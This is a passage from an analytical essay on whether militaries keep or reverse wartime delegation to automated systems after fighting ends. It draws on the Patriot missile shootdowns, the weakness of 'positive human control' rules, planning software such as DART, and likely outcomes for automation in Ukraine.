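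Wartime learning can therefore lead a government to delegate more than it would if it could see all the costs, perhaps through a series of steps that each look sensible on the available evidence. It can also lead a government to delegate too little, because one shocking accident can discredit a system that saves lives on balance. If Iraq had fired more missiles after 2 April 2003, the order restraining Patriot might have led to more deaths than the shootdowns did.

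### Whether delegation lasts into peacetime

Few studies show what happens to wartime delegation after the fighting ends, and Patriot is again the best-documented case. The army continued to trust Patriot's automatic mode during the twelve years between the two wars with Iraq. Delegation increased in practice, although nobody had decided it should. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system to run itself, so the army gave the system more control each time it cut training. But Iraq remained hostile throughout those years, so the army may have kept up this wartime practice out of fear.

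The reversal lasted too. In 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. In both periods, the army largely kept the arrangement it had at the end of the last war. That makes sense if armies change mainly in response to results, because they see few results in peacetime. But this is one weapon in one army, and the pattern may differ for other systems.

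Formal rules did little to limit delegation. Hawley writes that American air defences had to remain under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but that nobody clearly defined the term and it had little effect. In practice, it could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, likewise warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, because people tend to rely on automation even when other evidence contradicts it. She is more hopeful than Hawley that armed forces can manage this problem, since they can test their systems and train their users unusually thoroughly.

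Design also makes reversal harder. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military fields a system. ARI campaigns for rules requiring independent checks before the government awards a contract, but the Patriot case supports its argument. Commanders could change their orders within days, yet the automatic mode remained mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence it. A drone that receives software updates by radio or cable should be easier to change, if its makers left room for a human decision.

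Whether delegation is reversed probably depends as much on its drawbacks in peacetime as on how it was designed. Merchant captains gave up their choice of route to naval staff in 1917 but got it back after the war, because convoys slowed trade and were no longer needed once the submarine threat had ended. By contrast, planning software saves work in peacetime too. The US military used an AI planning tool called DART to organise transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and according to the Belfer Center, its success encouraged more investment in military AI.

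Some delegation lasts because peacetime provides plenty of feedback. Kahn's example is the F/A-18, the type of jet that the Patriot shot down. Its pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. Carriers launch jets constantly in peacetime, and a bad launch is obvious at once. The navy can therefore be much more confident in this computer than the army could be in software that had to recognise enemy missiles but rarely encountered one.

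These cases suggest that some kinds of delegation in Ukraine are more likely to outlast a ceasefire than others. Software that searches video saves labour, so the army will probably keep it. Terminal guidance costs little to store and would be useful if the war resumed. An air defence that fires automatically would be much riskier once airliners returned to Ukrainian skies, so commanders would have a strong reason to switch it off. If Russia remained a threat, though, fear could lead both armies to keep automating long after they had stopped learning from battle.
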